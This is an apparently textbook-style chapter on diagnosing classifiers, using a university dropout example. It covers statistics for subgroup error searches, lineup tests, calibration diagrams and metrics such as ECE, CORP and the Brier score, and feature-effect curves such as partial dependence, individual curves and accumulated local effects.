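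The participants had no good way to tell which of their hypotheses were right. Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of a group's pictures fitted one description, although many earlier evaluations had assumed that such groups are useful. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for errors, so they may pick out the few pizza pictures that the model got wrong and leave behind the many that it got right. The group then looks coherent and has a high error rate, even though the errors have nothing to do with pizza.

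People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each group. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that the algorithms produced, and for 30%, each gave a different description.

The percentages are approximate because the researchers found the matching pictures with another model, which favoured clear views. For broccoli, the detector's accuracy was 88% on the retrieved pictures and 58% on all broccoli pictures. The researchers therefore compared each hypothesis with pictures retrieved in the same way, and their main findings held under two other retrieval methods. Some of the researchers had helped to develop PlaneSpot, which makes its weaker result more credible. It is less clear whether the figures would be similar for people who know their data well, such as doctors looking at scans.

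More recent studies have rarely measured whether people reach correct conclusions. Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists use Divisi for about an hour each. In one task, they looked for types of airline passenger for whom a classifier of satisfaction did worse than its overall error rate of 4.8%. All 13 quickly named some types, and eight picked out customers outside the loyalty programme. The study recorded what they did and thought, but did not score their conclusions. For *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners said which of two tools they preferred. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores algorithms without people, by how many of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group belong to a problem group the researchers already knew about. This measures how well an algorithm recovers known problems, but a person could still misdescribe the pictures it groups together.

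### How a search produces false alarms

In the dropout example, we can check how easily chance could produce the gap between part-time students and the rest. If part-time study made no difference, the error rates of the two groups would differ only by luck. The usual test divides the observed gap by the size of gap that luck typically produces:

z = (e₁ − e₂) / √[e(1 − e)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in the subgroup and among the other students, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students in those two groups, and e is the overall error rate. For part-time students, z = 0.118 / 0.031, or about 3.8. If there were no real difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 8,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0001).

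Suppose the university also finds 30 students aged 40 or over who failed the first assignment. The classifier gets eight of them wrong, or 27%, compared with 132 of the other 970, or 14%. Both the error rate and the effect size (0.33) are higher than for part-time students. But z is only about 2.0 (p ≈ 0.04), because there are only eight errors. If the university drew 30 students at random, it would get eight or more errors about one time in 20.

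If a tutor had already suspected a problem with these older students, this would be weak evidence of one. It would be much weaker if the tutor had found them by searching 100 subgroups. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, such a search produces five false alarms on average when no subgroup really differs. If the 100 tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

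The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. With 100 tests the limit becomes 0.0005. Of the two groups, only the part-time students have a p-value below it. The classifier may still work poorly for the older students, since a test on 30 people can easily miss a real difference.

The number of tests has to include every subgroup the analyst looked at, even those dismissed at a glance. The result for part-time students would still be significant after a search over 380 subgroups, but not after one over 1,000 or 1.3 million. Many subgroups overlap, as married people and husbands do in the census data, which makes the correction stricter than necessary.

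The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported subgroups, here to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/100, the next with 0.05 × 2/100, and so on. It then reports every subgroup up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

Chung and colleagues object that both methods need to know the number of tests in advance, while someone exploring data decides what to test as they go. Slice Finder instead uses a method called α-investing. The analyst starts with a budget for false alarms. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds some back. Slice Finder tests the simplest and largest subgroups first and risks the whole budget on each test, assuming that most real problems will come early. If they don't, the budget may run out before the later tests.

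None of these corrections shows whether a difference is big enough to matter. With 100,000 students instead of 1,000, a gap of one percentage point between part-time students and the rest would give a z of about 3.3. Slice Finder therefore also requires a minimum effect size.

### Confirmation on fresh data

The most dependable remedy is to find a subgroup in one set of cases and test it in another. The new test needs no correction for the search, because the new cases did not influence which subgroup the analyst chose. It also gives a fairer estimate of the gap, which usually shrinks in new data because searching for high error rates favours subgroups where chance has added to the errors.

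The university could have searched 500 of its held-out students for gaps and kept the other 500 for confirmation. The second group would include about 75 part-time students, and if the error rates stayed the same, z would be about 2.7 (p ≈ 0.007), which is convincing for a single planned test. But it would include only about 15 of the older students, too few to settle whether their gap is real. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a gap as large as the one it observed, the university would need about 70 new older students. Since they make up 3% of the total, that means waiting for more than 2,000 new students.

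Divisi builds in such a split, finding subgroups in one part of the data and showing their error rates in the other. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, five of the 13 data scientists still wondered whether the patterns were random or spurious. They had some reason to, because Divisi lets people re-rank the subgroups and edit their definitions while looking at figures from the second part. Someone who does this repeatedly and keeps the worst subgroup has searched the second part too, and would need a third, untouched part to confirm the result.

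Fresh data can show that a gap in error rates is real, but not what causes it. If most part-time students have jobs and miss the same morning class, the classifier may be making errors because of their attendance records, and it may misclassify full-time students with similar records just as often.

### The lineup protocol

The z test works for a subgroup that someone can define and count, but analysts also see patterns that are harder to put into a formula. Suppose the university colours a grid of age against attendance by error rate and notices a dark patch in one corner. Whether the patch means anything depends on how often such patches appear by chance, which people judge poorly from a single picture. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) cites a published study in which researchers saw a clear separation between groups of genes in a plot, although the groups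 did not differ.

In the lineup protocol, which Andreas Buja and co-authors proposed in 2009, the analyst places the real plot at random among null plots, usually 19, made from data without the pattern in question. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data have no pattern either, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct pick is evidence of a pattern at the 5% significance level. Several viewers give stronger evidence, but not as much as independent tests would, because they all see the same null plots.

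Li and colleagues study regression models, where the analyst simulates new errors from the fitted model. For a classifier, there are a few ways to make the null plots, and each answers a slightly different question:

- **Shuffle the errors.** Keep every student's age and attendance, but deal out the 140 errors at random among the 1,000 students, and draw the grid again. Nineteen shuffles give 19 null plots. If a viewer picks out the real grid, the errors probably depend on age or attendance.
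- **Shuffle among similar scores.** Students who score near 0.5 are hard to classify, so a corner of the grid with many such students will be dark anyway. If the analyst swaps errors only between students with similar scores, the null plots have this feature too, and the real grid stands out only if there is something more.
- **Simulate the outcomes.** Keep the scores and draw new outcomes from them, so that a student who scores 0.3 drops out in about 30% of the simulations. Then count the errors again. These plots show what to expect if every score were a true probability, which is also the assumption behind the consistency bands on a calibration plot.

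If the real plot was chosen by a search, each null plot must be chosen the same way. Suppose the university picked the older students as the worst of 100 subgroups. To make each of the 19 null plots, it should shuffle the errors, search the same 100 subgroups and plot the worst one. A lineup that showed the same 30 students in every plot would not account for the number of subgroups searched, which is the mistake the Bonferroni correction prevents.

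A correct pick rules out only the assumption used to generate the null plots. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) notes that the viewer can also say what stood out, which can point to a problem nobody thought to test for. But lineups take people's time, and Li and colleagues see no reason to use one where an adequate test exists. The z test is enough for the part-time students, so no lineup is needed there.

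### Intuition and noisy plots

Most people read plots without a lineup. In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) studied how well people cope with noise when they rely on what they already believe. In an online experiment, 222 participants each answered 24 questions about how two things are related, such as time on social media and hours of sleep. They first used sliders to set the relationship they expected and how sure they were. They then saw a plot of 7, 15 or 30 data points, drawn at random from a model that the researchers treated as the truth, and could change their answer.

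The researchers compared participants' final answers with two statistical estimates. One used the data alone, and the other combined the data with the participant's prior belief by Bayes' rule. When the sample matched the truth, the estimate from the data alone was 3.8 times as close to the truth as the typical participant's answer, and the estimate that included the prior belief was 2.1 times as close.

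Misleading samples reversed the order of accuracy. In 14% of cases, the sample correlation was off by 0.4 or more. When it was off by 0.4, participants were 1.7 times as close to the truth as the estimate that started from their own beliefs, and four times as close as the estimate from the data alone. Many seem to have discounted plots that looked implausible more than Bayes' rule justifies. Misleading samples swayed participants less on questions where people broadly agree about the answer.

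Participants were also overconfident, and their answers varied more than either estimate. In a second experiment with 148 people, the researchers made the true relationships more or less uncertain. People still did worse than the statistical estimates by about the same amount, though the researchers had expected them to catch up when uncertainty was high.

The design gave intuition a considerable advantage because the "true" relationships were averages of what 61 other online workers believed. A participant who ignored the plot and gave the conventional answer would often have been close to the "truth". Koonchanok and colleagues acknowledge that their topics were matters of common sense and that the participants were probably not experts. They also acknowledge that participants saw at most 30 data points and could not choose which plots to look at.

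An analyst who searches for a classifier's errors may have no common wisdom to draw on about whether, for example, older students who failed their first assignment are hard to classify. The analyst also sees this subgroup because its error rate was among the highest in the search, so its sample is much more likely to be extreme than one drawn at random. Scepticism is reasonable, but the analyst can't tell from intuition whether the subgroup will still have a higher error rate among next year's students.

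## Do the predicted probabilities match what happens?

A tutor who sees a student's score of 0.75 will probably conclude that about three in four students with that score drop out. Neither a confusion matrix nor a ROC curve can confirm this.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores agree with observed frequencies. Formally, let f(X) be the score of a randomly chosen case, and let Y be 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is not. The classifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

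P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s.

The left side is the share of positives among all cases with score s, so the definition applies to groups of cases. A student who scores 0.75 either drops out or doesn't, and neither outcome proves the score wrong. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the British weather service on the same point. A dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain, but over the long run it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast.

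Calibration matters whenever someone acts on a score. The university's threshold of 0.2 for offering an appointment implies that reaching one real dropout is worth four wasted appointments. If only 10% of the students who score just above 0.2 drop out, each appointment with them has an expected gain of 0.4 and an expected waste of 0.9, in units of one wasted appointment.

### How to build a reliability diagram

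Few students share exactly the same score, so the analyst groups similar scores into bins. For each bin, the analyst plots the share of students who dropped out against the mean score. If the point lies on the diagonal, the two agree. The scores in that bin are too high if the point lies below the diagonal and too low if it lies above.

The table gives the points for the dropout classifier, with the five score bands from the earlier histograms as bins.

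| Score | Students | Mean score | Dropouts | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 592 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 98 | 0.19 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 90 | 0.39 | 34 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 165 | 0.60 | 96 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 55 | 0.83 | 44 | 0.80 |

All five points lie close to the diagonal. Some diagrams plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean score. The centre of the top bin is 0.85, so plotting the point there would make the gap look like 0.05 instead of 0.03. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that this distortion can reach half the width of a bin. It can make a calibrated classifier look poorly calibrated, or hide poor calibration.

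Suppose the university tests a second classifier. It gives 40 students scores between 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.75, and 24 of them drop out. The observed frequency is 0.60, so the point lies 0.15 below the diagonal.

Some of that gap could be due to chance. If each of the 40 students really had a 75% chance of dropping out, the number of dropouts would fall between 25 and 34 at least 90% of the time. The observed 24 is just outside this range but at the edge of the 95% range, 24 to 35. The bin is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration. If the bin held ten students and six dropped out, the gap would again be 0.15, but six or fewer would drop out about 22% of the time even if the classifier were calibrated. With ten bins in a diagram, a gap is also more likely to appear by chance in at least one of them, which is the multiple comparisons problem again.

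The same caution applies to one of the oldest examples, a set of 123 rain forecasts that a meteorologist named Hallenbeck tabulated in ten bins in 1920. Silva Filho and colleagues plot the table and find that most of the forecasts were slightly too low. In the 40% to 49% bin, for example, it rained after 8 of 15 forecasts, or 53%. But even if the forecasts were calibrated, chance alone would produce rain after 8 or more of those 15 about a third of the time.

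### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean score in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total number of cases. For the first dropout classifier, the sum is about 0.010, so a bin's mean score is typically about one percentage point away from its observed frequency. For the second classifier, the bin with 40 students adds 40/1,000 × 0.15 = 0.006 to the sum.

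Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. With these five bands and 1,000 students, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.017 on average, so 0.010 is no evidence of a problem. Splitting each band into four would roughly double that average. Comparing two ECE figures makes little sense unless they come from the same bands and similar numbers of cases.

There is also no agreed limit for a good ECE, according to Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) in *Socrates Loss*. They call anything below 0.10 acceptable for less critical tasks. A classifier that gives every student a zero probability of dropping out would meet that standard at the university where 5% drop out, since its ECE is 0.05.

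The ECE takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. A signed version shows the direction, but Sumler, Devlin and colleagues point out in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that bins with opposite errors can then cancel. A value near zero can therefore mean either good calibration or large errors in opposite directions.

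Still, the ECE can reveal differences that the AUC misses. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* (Wu, Duan and Luo, 2026) used data from the first four weeks of each course to predict which distance-learning students would withdraw. On 4,359 held-out students, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, both had an AUC of 0.792. With 15 bins, the random forest's ECE was 0.077 and XGBoost's was 0.034. A university that only ranks students could use either model, but one that reads the scores as probabilities has a reason to prefer XGBoost.

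Part of the difference may come from how Wu and colleagues trained the models. The three classifiers with the highest ECE, including the random forest, were the ones they trained with extra weight on the rarer class, students who withdrew. Such weights tend to raise the scores because the algorithm learns as though withdrawals were more common than they are. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in an experiment with artificial data. One of ten classes made up 90% of the cases, and resampling the training data to even out the classes made the scores for the rare classes far too high.

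### How the bins change the picture

The analyst has to choose how many bins to use, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The three diagrams look very different, and a bin with few forecasts produces a sharp spike. Xenopoulos and colleagues found the same kind of change between 8 and 10 bins for a random forest that classifies breast tumours.

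With few bins, each point averages many cases and is fairly stable, but opposite errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose students who score just above 0.5 drop out 65% of the time and those who score just below 0.7 drop out 55% of the time. If the groups are the same size, a single bin containing both has a mean score of 0.6 and an observed frequency of 0.6. Narrower bins would separate the groups, but each point would be noisier.

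The analyst also has to choose the type of bin. Equal-width bins cover score ranges of the same size, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, but some may hold hardly any cases. Equal-frequency bins each hold the same number of cases. For the dropout classifier, ten equal-frequency bins would hold 100 students each, and almost six of the ten would lie below a score of 0.1. All 55 students who score above 0.7 would share the last bin with 45 lower-scoring students, so the diagram would show little about the scores that matter most to the tutors. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model that looks well calibrated with equal-frequency bins but has visible errors between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins.

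Putting the same number of cases in each bin does not remove the instability either. Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute what remains mostly to many cases sharing a score that falls on the boundary between two bins. They add that the problem can persist in large datasets.

### Consistency bands

A consistency band shows how far a calibrated classifier's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. Bröcker and Smith introduced the method in 2007. For the university, it works like this:

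1. Draw 1,000 scores at random from the actual scores, allowing repeats.
2. For each score, simulate an outcome, treating the score as a true probability.
3. Draw the reliability diagram for these simulated students.
4. Repeat this many times, and shade the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each score.

If the observed curve leaves the consistency band, chance is a poor explanation for the gap at that score, so the band helps to judge whether the classifier is miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish this band from a confidence band, which surrounds the observed curve and shows where the true curve could plausibly be. The confidence band helps to judge how large the miscalibration is.

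Both bands assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable. But students in the same course may all drop out because of one bad lecturer. In that case, 40 students carry less information than 40 independent cases, and the bands will be too narrow.

### Isotonic regression and smoothing

Dimitriadis and colleagues also propose CORP, a method that sets the bins from the data. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. The algorithm starts with each distinct score as its own bin and merges two neighboring bins whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher observed frequency.

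For example, six students have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fifth and sixth drop out. The observed frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second student's frequency is higher than the third's, so the algorithm merges the two into a bin with a frequency of 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth student's frequency, so the algorithm merges the second, third and fourth students into a bin with a frequency of 1/3. The frequencies are now 0, 1/3, 1 and 1. They no longer fall as the score rises, so the algorithm stops. The curve is flat at 1/3 for scores from 0.3 to 0.6.

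Flat stretches mark ranges where a higher score does not go with a higher observed frequency. One of the forecasts for Niamey came from a leading European system that runs 52 weather simulations and reports the share in which it rains. When this share was between 17% and 38%, it rained on 12.5% of days. When it was between 40% and 81%, it rained on 48% of days. A forecast of 80% therefore gave the public almost no more reason to expect rain than a forecast of 40%.

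CORP has no settings to adjust, so two analysts with the same data get the same curve. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, its curve was closer to the true one than a curve from ordinary bins at every sample size, except where the true curve was nearly flat. CORP assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. This is usually reasonable, but if a classifier gives some low-risk students very high scores by mistake, the true frequency can dip at those scores, and CORP will hide the dip by averaging over it.

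Isotonic regression can also correct the scores, by replacing each score with the height of the curve. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, a later paper on CORP, describes this as the older use of the method. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the corrected scores always have zero calibration error on the data used to fit the curve. A perfect diagonal on those same students is therefore guaranteed, so the university would have to test the corrected scores on other students to find out whether they are well calibrated.

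Kernel smoothing does away with bins altogether. To find the height of the curve at a score s, the analyst takes a weighted average of all outcomes, with the most weight on students whose scores are close to s:

observed frequency at s = Σ K((s − sᵢ)/h) yᵢ / Σ K((s − sᵢ)/h).

Here sᵢ and yᵢ are the score and outcome of student i, K is a bell-shaped function, and h is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall as scores get further from s. With h = 0.05, a student whose score differs from s by 0.05 counts about 61% as much as one whose score is exactly s, and a student whose score differs by 0.15 counts about 1% as much. This method has no bin boundaries, but choosing the bandwidth involves the same compromise as choosing the width of a bin.

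Calibrate, a tool by Xenopoulos and colleagues, fits a second model that predicts the outcome from the classifier's score alone, and plots its predictions as the calibration curve. In their breast tumour example, the curve hardly changed when they varied the second model's settings. The model they chose produces a stepped curve, and one of the four experts who tried the tool mistook the steps for real changes in calibration. That expert found a smooth version much more intuitive. The same four experts had helped set the tool's requirements, and there was no larger user study.

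Whatever the method, the calibration curve needs a histogram of the scores beside it. Without one, a gap that affects three students looks the same as a gap that affects 300. In Calibrate, the analyst can also select part of the curve and see the individual cases it represents.

### What a perfect diagonal leaves open

Suppose a classifier gives all 1,000 students a 0.2 probability of dropping out, and 200 of them do. The reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. But the scores can't help a tutor decide whom to call first, and the AUC is 0.5. Xenopoulos and colleagues produced such a model by training a neural network on one feature that had nothing to do with the outcome.

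The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), takes both properties into account. Dimitriadis and colleagues split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Lower Brier scores are better. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecast that always predicts the overall frequency of the event. Miscalibration is how much the Brier score falls when the height of the CORP curve replaces each predicted probability. Discrimination is how much lower the Brier score of these corrected probabilities is than that of the constant forecast.

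The classifier that gives everyone 0.2 has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If we replace each student's score with the mean score of their band, the first dropout classifier has almost no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.067, so its Brier score is about 0.093.

The Niamey forecasts show why the parts are worth separating. The uncertainty is 0.244 for all of them.

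| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weather simulations | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| The same simulations after a statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Statistical model without simulations | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

The last two forecasts are about equally well calibrated, but the statistical model separates wet days from dry ones much better. The uncorrected simulations do worse than a constant forecast, yet they separate wet days from dry ones better than the corrected version does. Their problem is mainly that their probabilities are poorly calibrated, which is easier to fix than a lack of information. With only 92 days, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

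Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, extend the CORP diagram to models that predict quantities and find the same problem. Two models that predicted the size of a butterfly population were both reliable, but one was a null model, which uses no predictors.

### Subgroups that cancel out

A classifier's points can also lie on the diagonal because its errors for two groups cancel. Suppose that 50 students who commute and 50 who live on campus all score 0.6, and that 40 of the commuters (80%) and 20 of the residents (40%) drop out. In total, 60 of the 100 students drop out, so the point is exactly on the diagonal, although the score is 20 percentage points too low for commuters and 20 too high for residents. Better bins, smoother curves and consistency bands can't reveal this, because they use only the scores and the outcomes.

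A model can look well calibrated overall but not within a particular group, so the analyst needs a separate curve for each group. The tool Calibrate lets people select a range of a feature, such as age, and draws the curve for the cases in that range. Xenopoulos and colleagues used it to examine three models that predicted which criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The models used sex, the type of charge and earlier offences, but not age. Across all defendants, a neural network and a logistic regression looked well calibrated, and a random forest was off only at very low and very high scores. For defendants over 45, all three models gave scores that were too high. Adding age as a feature improved calibration for these defendants, with no large change in accuracy.

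The improvement supports their explanation that the models lacked a relevant feature. But they noticed the role of age while browsing the test data, and describe such findings as starting points for hypotheses.

Someone who doesn't know which groups to compare can use a grouping diagram, one of the less common plots described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025). It splits the cases in each bin into two groups by their features, choosing the split that makes the groups' observed frequencies differ most, and shows both frequencies beside the bin's average. Like any subgroups found by a search, the two groups need checking on fresh data.

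### More than two classes

With more than two classes, there are two common reliability diagrams, and their axes differ.

A class-wise diagram shows the score for one class on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that belong to that class on the vertical axis. The diagrams so far have been class-wise, with "dropout" as the class. A top-class diagram uses only the highest-scoring class for each case. The horizontal axis shows that class's score, usually called the confidence, and the vertical axis shows accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly.

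A student with a dropout score of 0.02 has a finisher score of 0.98, so the student appears at the far left of the class-wise diagram for dropouts and at the far right of the top-class diagram. With two classes, the left half of a top-class diagram is always empty, because the higher of two scores that add up to 1 is at least 0.5. With ten classes, the highest score can be as low as 0.1.

The two diagrams can give different results for the same predictions. Suppose that half the students score 0.3 and 20% of them drop out, while the other half score 0.7 and 60% drop out. In the class-wise diagram, both points lie 0.1 below the diagonal because the classifier overestimates the risk for both groups. In the top-class diagram, all the students have a confidence of 0.7, so there is only one point. The classifier is right about 80% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 70% overall, which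 puts that point exactly on the diagonal. When there are two classes, the two definitions are equivalent only if the analyst draws a separate top-class curve for each predicted label, although Silva Filho and colleagues treat them as equivalent without that condition.

With three or more classes, a classifier's confidence can be miscalibrated even when its scores for each class are perfectly calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues constructed a 40-case example in which this happens. The classifier is right about 7 of the 20 cases where its confidence is 0.4, when calibrated confidence would require 8.

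A stricter definition of calibration requires the whole list of scores to be right. Among all cases with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, the classes should occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Lane notes that meeting this definition can matter for safety when a less likely outcome would have severe consequences. The definition is hard to check because few cases share the same list of scores.

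### Calibration-sharpness diagrams

The trick of giving every case the same score is harder to detect in a top-class diagram. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* with a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They kept its labels but replaced its confidence in every label with a single number, the network's accuracy on 10,000 photographs, then tested it on 40,000 others.

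| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

Temperature scaling is a standard correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into scores. The version with constant confidence looks best by accuracy and ECE, although it no longer distinguishes easy photographs from hard ones. That loss shows up in the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all 1,000 classes. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers on calibration report mainly accuracy and ECE, and some report nothing else.

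Their remedy is the calibration-sharpness diagram, which combines a smoothed top-class curve, a band around that curve and a smoothed histogram of the confidence values. The band's width at each confidence level is the average loss there, such as the Brier score, minus the part that comes from miscalibration. A wide band is bad because the predictions would still have a high loss if the curve were on the diagonal. Readers used to confidence bands could easily misread this one, which does not represent statistical uncertainty or shrink towards zero with more data.

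For the correction that gives every prediction the same confidence, the diagram shows a single spike in the histogram and a very wide band. The diagram also helped to compare two other corrections. In an ordinary reliability diagram, one of them looked badly calibrated at a confidence of about 0.2, but the histogram showed that it made hardly any predictions there.

However, the band doesn't show when errors in different subgroups cancel out. Nobody knows each student's true probability of dropping out, so the analyst has to calculate the loss from the outcomes. For the 100 students who all score 0.6, the average squared error is 0.24 whether or not commuters and residents differ. The analyst can see the problem only by comparing the classifier with a better one. A classifier that gives commuters 0.8 and residents 0.4 would have an average squared error of 0.20.

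### Language models' stated confidence

Analysts can also use a reliability diagram to check the confidence that a language model states in words or percentages. They ask the model questions with known answers, have it give a percentage with each answer, and plot the share of correct answers against the stated percentage. This is a top-class diagram, so a model that gives the same percentage for every answer could still have its one point exactly on the diagonal, if that percentage equals its accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge point out that early studies of language models' calibration reported only accuracy and ECE, which would not reveal that the stated confidence never varies. They also criticise a 2023 study of ways to elicit confidence for using the squared error of the stated confidence alone. By that measure, a model that chooses among 1,000 possible answers, is always wrong and states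 a confidence of 0.1% gets an almost perfect score. One model's curve is also weak evidence about another model's calibration. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found that neural networks can be overconfident, underconfident or a mixture of both, and that changing only the loss function can alter the pattern.

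## What does a feature-effect curve show?

A tutor may want to know how the dropout classifier's scores change with a student's age or attendance. A feature-effect curve plots the model's prediction on the vertical axis against one feature on the horizontal axis. Analysts draw these curves in several ways, which differ in what they average and over which students.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

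The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. To find it at age 20, the analyst takes all the students' records, changes every age to 20 and leaves the other features alone. The classifier scores the altered records, and the average score is the height of the curve at 20. The analyst then does the same for other ages. As a formula,

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, rᵢ),

where n is the number of students, f(v, rᵢ) is the score for age v, and rᵢ stands for student i's other features.

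With three students, we can do this by hand.

| Student | Score with age set to 20 | Score with age set to 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Each row above the bottom one is an individual curve, which shows the prediction for one student as age varies. The bottom row is the partial dependence curve, which is always the average of the individual curves. It rises from 0.4 to 0.5, although B's score rises by 0.2 and C's doesn't change. If some scores had fallen, the average could have been flat.

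The analyst also has to choose the ages at which to calculate the curve. *A Visual Analytics Conceptual Framework for Explorable and Steerable Partial Dependence Analysis* (Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) lists three common choices: every value in the data, equally spaced values, or percentiles. The choice matters if the prediction changes abruptly at a single value, because a coarse grid can miss the change.

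Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting all the individual curves together. If the model is additive in age, meaning its prediction is one function of age plus another function of everything else, the curves are parallel. If they aren't, age interacts with at least one other feature. Parallel curves can be hard to recognise when they start at different heights, so the analyst can subtract each curve's starting value to centre them. Centred at age 20, the three students' curves start at 0 and end at 0.1, 0.2 and 0. Colouring the curves by a second feature, such as part-time study, can suggest what separates the students whose scores rise from the others.

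Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a random forest that classified 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had diabetes. The average curve rose with the thickness of the skin on the back of the arm, which makes sense because thick skin there is a sign of obesity. But many individual curves stayed flat even at high thickness, while others rose much more than the average. A doctor who saw only the average curve would expect a moderate increase for everyone.

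The fitted model does contain these differences, but it may have learned them from noise. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues used the lineup protocol. To make the null plots, they fitted an additive model to the data, simulated new outcomes from it and refitted the original type of model to each simulated dataset. In a trial of two depression treatments, the real plot was easy to pick out. In data on 5,000 white wines, the individual curves for acidity seemed to differ between strong and weak wines, but the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the null plots. The team judged both lineups themselves rather than asking viewers who had never seen the real plot.

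### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence sets every student's age to the same value, such as 40, and averages the classifier's scores. Some students' other features rarely occur at that age, so the classifier has to extrapolate. The analyst could instead average the scores of only the students who are about 40. But if older students also attend less, the resulting curve would mix the effect of age with that of attendance.

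Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The method averages changes in the score instead of the scores themselves:

1. Divide the feature into intervals that hold about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, calculate the score with the feature set to the bottom of the interval and again with it set to the top. Leave the other features as they are.
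3. Average the changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Centre the curve by subtracting a constant, so that its average over all cases is zero.

Here are the first three steps for six invented students and three age intervals.

| Age interval | Student's age | Score at the bottom | Score at the top | Change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 22 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 | |
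| | 21 | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 22 to 30 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.08 | |
| | 28 | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 30 to 50 | 35 | 0.40 | 0.48 | +0.08 | |
| | 44 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.09 |

Adding up the averages gives 0 at age 18, 0.03 at 22, 0.09 at 30 and 0.18 at 50. For the last step, Apley gives each student the height at the top of their interval. The average of these heights is 0.10, so the finished curve runs from −0.10 at 18 through −0.07 and −0.01 to +0.08 at 50. As a formula, before centring,

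ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)].

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum runs over the nₖ students in interval k, which goes from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ.

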